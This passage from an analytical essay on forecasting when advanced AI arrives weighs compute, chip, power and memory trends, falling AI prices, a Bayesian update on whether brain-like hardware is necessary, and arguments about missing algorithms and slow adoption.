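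Other forecasts are later. In February, METR's simpler model, which has 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, predicted that more than 99% of AI research would be automated in late 2032. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. But a later date isn't necessarily more cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little.

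### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives hardware a larger role. It simulates the whole economy as a loop in which investment pays for effective compute, effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, and automation increases output, leaving more money to invest. Limits on investment and energy slow the loop, as does the heat that very large amounts of computation would release.

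GATE also keeps a link to biology. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE sets the training computation needed for AGI by the same method as Bio Anchors, then adds the effect of AI doing AI research. It has no single forecast date because users run scenarios with their own assumptions.

The amount of hardware can change a forecast by years, whatever kind of chip supplies it. A lot depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate the first 20%. If it takes 10,000 times as much, effective compute would grow by that factor in about four years at the rates measured for 2020 to 2025. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate but computation stopped growing, it would take more than eight years. Even that is probably too optimistic, since researchers need computation to find better algorithms.

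These calculations are less exact than they look. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the results of Davidson's similar model depend mostly on how fast and how far AI can automate research, and nobody knows either number well.

A more recent Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), explains why extra chips might help less than such models suggest. A second factory can make a second batch of goods, but a second research team may just repeat the first team's discoveries. If doubling the number of AI researchers made progress only 40% faster, a thousand times as many researchers would make it about 29 times as fast.

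### Chips, power and memory in 2026

Most of the growth in computation now comes from buying more chips, not from chips getting cheaper. These figures come mainly from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*:

| Trend | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on computation | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computation | 3-fold |
| Computing capacity of AI chips | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | 4.6-fold |
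| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If this spending grew fourfold a year for another four years, it would reach about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the US economy. Growth has to slow before then, and cheaper chips will matter more when it does.

Data centres also take longer to build as they get bigger. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computation adds a year to the wait. Under that assumption, a stock that would have grown fourfold a year grows only about 2.4-fold. Training runs may keep growing fivefold a year for a year or two longer, because companies can give training a bigger share of their chips.

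Chip production is still rising quickly. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, with the combined computing power of 2 million of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. That was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. Memory is a tighter constraint. In an article on Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, Mujtaba described a 435% surge in memory prices.

Memory also helps explain why the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than the number of operations chips can do per second. An AI agent writes long sequences of tokens, and the speed of memory and of the links between chips often limits how fast it writes. Epoch AI includes both speeds in its measure of agent capacity. A forecaster who counted only FLOP/s would have missed more than a third of the growth in agent capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale.

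Power is harder to expand. If chips did 40% more work per joule each year while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, their electricity use would rise by about 86% a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also lists training data as something that may not keep up with the growth of AI systems.

### Why chip prices explain so little

The price of getting a given benchmark score from AI fell about 13-fold a year, which Roodman and Bye (2026) describe as six times faster than the price of computation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they found the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks at different times.

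This comparison uses logarithms, because yearly improvements multiply. If the performance a dollar buys rises 1.5-fold a year, chip prices account for:

log 1.5 / log 13 ≈ 0.16

That is about a sixth of the fall. The other factors together reduced the price almost ninefold a year. They include smaller and better-trained models, more efficient software, and competition between companies.

For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for 0.04 cents a question. If only chip prices had changed, each question would still have cost about 16 cents.

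Hardware's share of the fall in AI prices depends on how long ago AI first reached a given test score. The price of reaching that score falls about 75-fold a year at first, partly because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. Two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year, and chips account for about a quarter of the decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test.

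One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the price cuts. Another pointed out that businesses also pay for retries and for people to check the work, and that those costs may fall much more slowly.

The one-sixth figure shows only that a forecaster who followed chip prices alone would have badly underestimated how quickly AI was getting cheaper. It doesn't mean that hardware contributes only a sixth of AI progress, because companies often use a much larger model to help develop a cheap one, and they find better algorithms by running experiments on large numbers of chips.

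### Updating the necessity claim

If general intelligence needs brain-like hardware, all the dates above are too early. A forecaster therefore has to decide how probable the necessity claim is. Bayes' rule shows how to revise that probability after seeing new evidence:

P(*N* given *E*) = P(*N*) × P(*E* if *N*) / [P(*N*) × P(*E* if *N*) + P(not *N*) × P(*E* if not *N*)]

Here *N* is the necessity claim and *E* is the evidence, in this case what AI has achieved on matrix hardware. One recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026, having found it with the company's AI, Claude. Claude runs on GPUs, TPUs and similar chips.

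The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving the necessity claim a 30% chance. She thinks results like this had a 5% chance of appearing by now if the claim is true, and a 50% chance if it's false. Then:

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.015 / 0.365 ≈ 4%

Different inputs can change the answer a lot:

| Starting probability | Chance of the results if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
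|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 47% |
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 25% | 50% | 18% |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 26% |

The fifth and sixth rows show the same result because only the ratio between the two chances matters. Someone who thinks AI was very lucky to get this far on any hardware should lower both chances, which may leave the result unchanged.

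A defender of the necessity claim would probably choose the last row. She could say that proving theorems isn't general intelligence, so the claim never ruled it out. That is partly fair, but the Bell Labs group doubted in 1987 that conventional computers could manage computer vision, and DARPA doubted in 2008 that programmable machines could cope with messy real-world conditions. AI running on matrix hardware has since made enormous progress on both. If supporters keep narrowing the claim to whatever AI can't do yet, it stops being useful for forecasting. A better defence would name something that matrix hardware will still be unable to do in 2030.

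It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. AI's successes in mathematics, programming and science come from similar models trained in similar ways, so they aren't independent. Counting three of them as independent results, each ten times as likely if the claim is false, would reduce its probability from 30% to about 0.04%. A forecaster should treat them more like one large piece of evidence than like several.

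The change from 30% to 4% has a noticeable effect on a timeline. Suppose she gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2035 if matrix hardware is enough, and 5% if it isn't. Her overall probability was:

(0.70 × 60%) + (0.30 × 5%) ≈ 44%

After the update, it is about 58%. Lowering the probability of the necessity claim from 4% to zero would add only about two more percentage points, so she would gain more by studying the 60% estimate.

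### Is a brain-like algorithm still missing?

An AI system could run on the right kind of hardware and still have the wrong algorithm. Several researchers think today's methods lack something the brain has. The record of neuromorphic chips is only weak evidence about this idea, because any missing algorithm might run well on a GPU.

Jeff Hawkins, who said in 2014 that effective AI would have to be built in silicon, now makes an argument that depends much less on chips. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that each of the cortex's many columns learns its own models of objects by tracking where the senses are as the body moves. The columns then vote on what they are perceiving. He thinks AI needs to learn through movement in this way, and to learn continuously. Numenta has turned the theory into software that runs on ordinary computers.

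LeCun set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions without predicting every detail, and to plan by trying out actions in that model. He doubts that language models can get there by predicting the next token. In talks, he has argued that their mistakes accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of ruining an answer, an answer of *n* tokens comes out right with probability:

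(1 − *e*)ⁿ

LeCun's argument assumes that a model can't notice and fix its mistakes. If it makes one fatal error per thousand tokens on average, a 1,000-token answer then succeeds 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never does. But an AI system can write something much longer if it can correct its errors. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). LeCun's argument is stronger for work that is harder to check.

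Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models get most of their ability from imitating people, whereas humans invented language, science and technology without anyone to imitate. He thinks a learning algorithm closer to the brain's could also invent such things without imitation, and that it would need surprisingly little computation once someone found it.

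On Byrnes's view, the growth of data centres is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because the date depends on discovering the right algorithm. Enough hardware may already exist, since a single Rubin GPU exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Someone who finds Byrnes convincing should therefore spread her forecast over a wider range of dates and include a chance of very sudden progress, not just move it later. Existing AI could also help find the algorithm. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, many automated researchers might soon be looking for it.

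Some tests support the idea that something is missing. According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, leading models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times without improving, and scored far below expert humans. A person would normally improve with that much practice. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

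These weaknesses may disappear with more training or better tools for remembering past attempts, as many earlier weaknesses have. *From AGI to ASI* takes the middle position that a sharp break from current methods may become necessary if scaling reaches its limits. This position deserves more weight than the necessity claim because it fits more of what has happened. A forecaster who initially gave a missing algorithm a 30% chance might reasonably use the 25% and 50% row in the table above, which lowers that chance to 18%.

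### Capable AI and its effects

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think forecasts of AI's abilities leave out the slowest step. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

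This matters because forecasters use "AI timeline" for different events. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will be able to outperform experts. Cotra forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If AI could do most office work in 2028 but companies took 15 years to reorganise around it, a chip that gave AI that ability a year earlier would barely affect when the wider change happened.

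The delay could be much shorter if AI also did the reorganising, or if new companies built around AI outcompeted the old ones. Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. Their argument is strongest where work needs permission, trust or physical equipment, and weakest inside AI companies, which can adopt a new model almost immediately.

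### What a new kind of chip could still change

A chip that did AI's calculations for a tenth of the price would equal nearly six years of chip improvement at the recent rate. But the price of a given AI ability already falls tenfold in about 11 months. The new chip would still give AI a large one-time boost if it could run the best models of the day, but the measured savings from spiking chips mostly come from small jobs that GPUs can't batch.

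A tenfold gain in energy efficiency might matter more, because companies can't expand the power supply as easily as they can improve software. If electricity use would otherwise grow 86% a year, a tenfold gain would offset almost four years of growth.

Trammell's argument suggests that faster AI researchers could be more useful than additional ones. Ten copies of an AI researcher may duplicate one another's work, but one that thinks ten times as fast can build on each result before starting the next experiment. NorthPole and Groq's chips already sacrifice capacity for quick responses. A faster researcher would still have to wait for experiments that require weeks of model training.

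Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop, so even a design started today would be ready at the end of 2028 or later, after the dates in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. Lip-Bu Tan's possible new architecture at Intel would arrive in the late 2030s at the earliest. New kinds of chip therefore matter mainly in slower scenarios, where scaling runs out of money or power, or where AI needs an algorithm that GPUs run badly. Lock-in could do the most damage if AI needs such an algorithm, since researchers may not test it properly on the hardware they have.

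**Who can build advanced AI.** Running a capable model is already fairly cheap. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models for a single consumer GPU trailed the leading models by a year or less. Building a leading model costs far more, and companies spend billions of dollars a quarter on computation. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

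A chip that trained large models well and didn't need the most advanced factories could narrow that gap. An algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects could do the same without a new chip. Export controls and limits on large data centres work by restricting access to hardware, so they would do much less to control who builds advanced AI if a small cluster of ordinary GPUs were enough.
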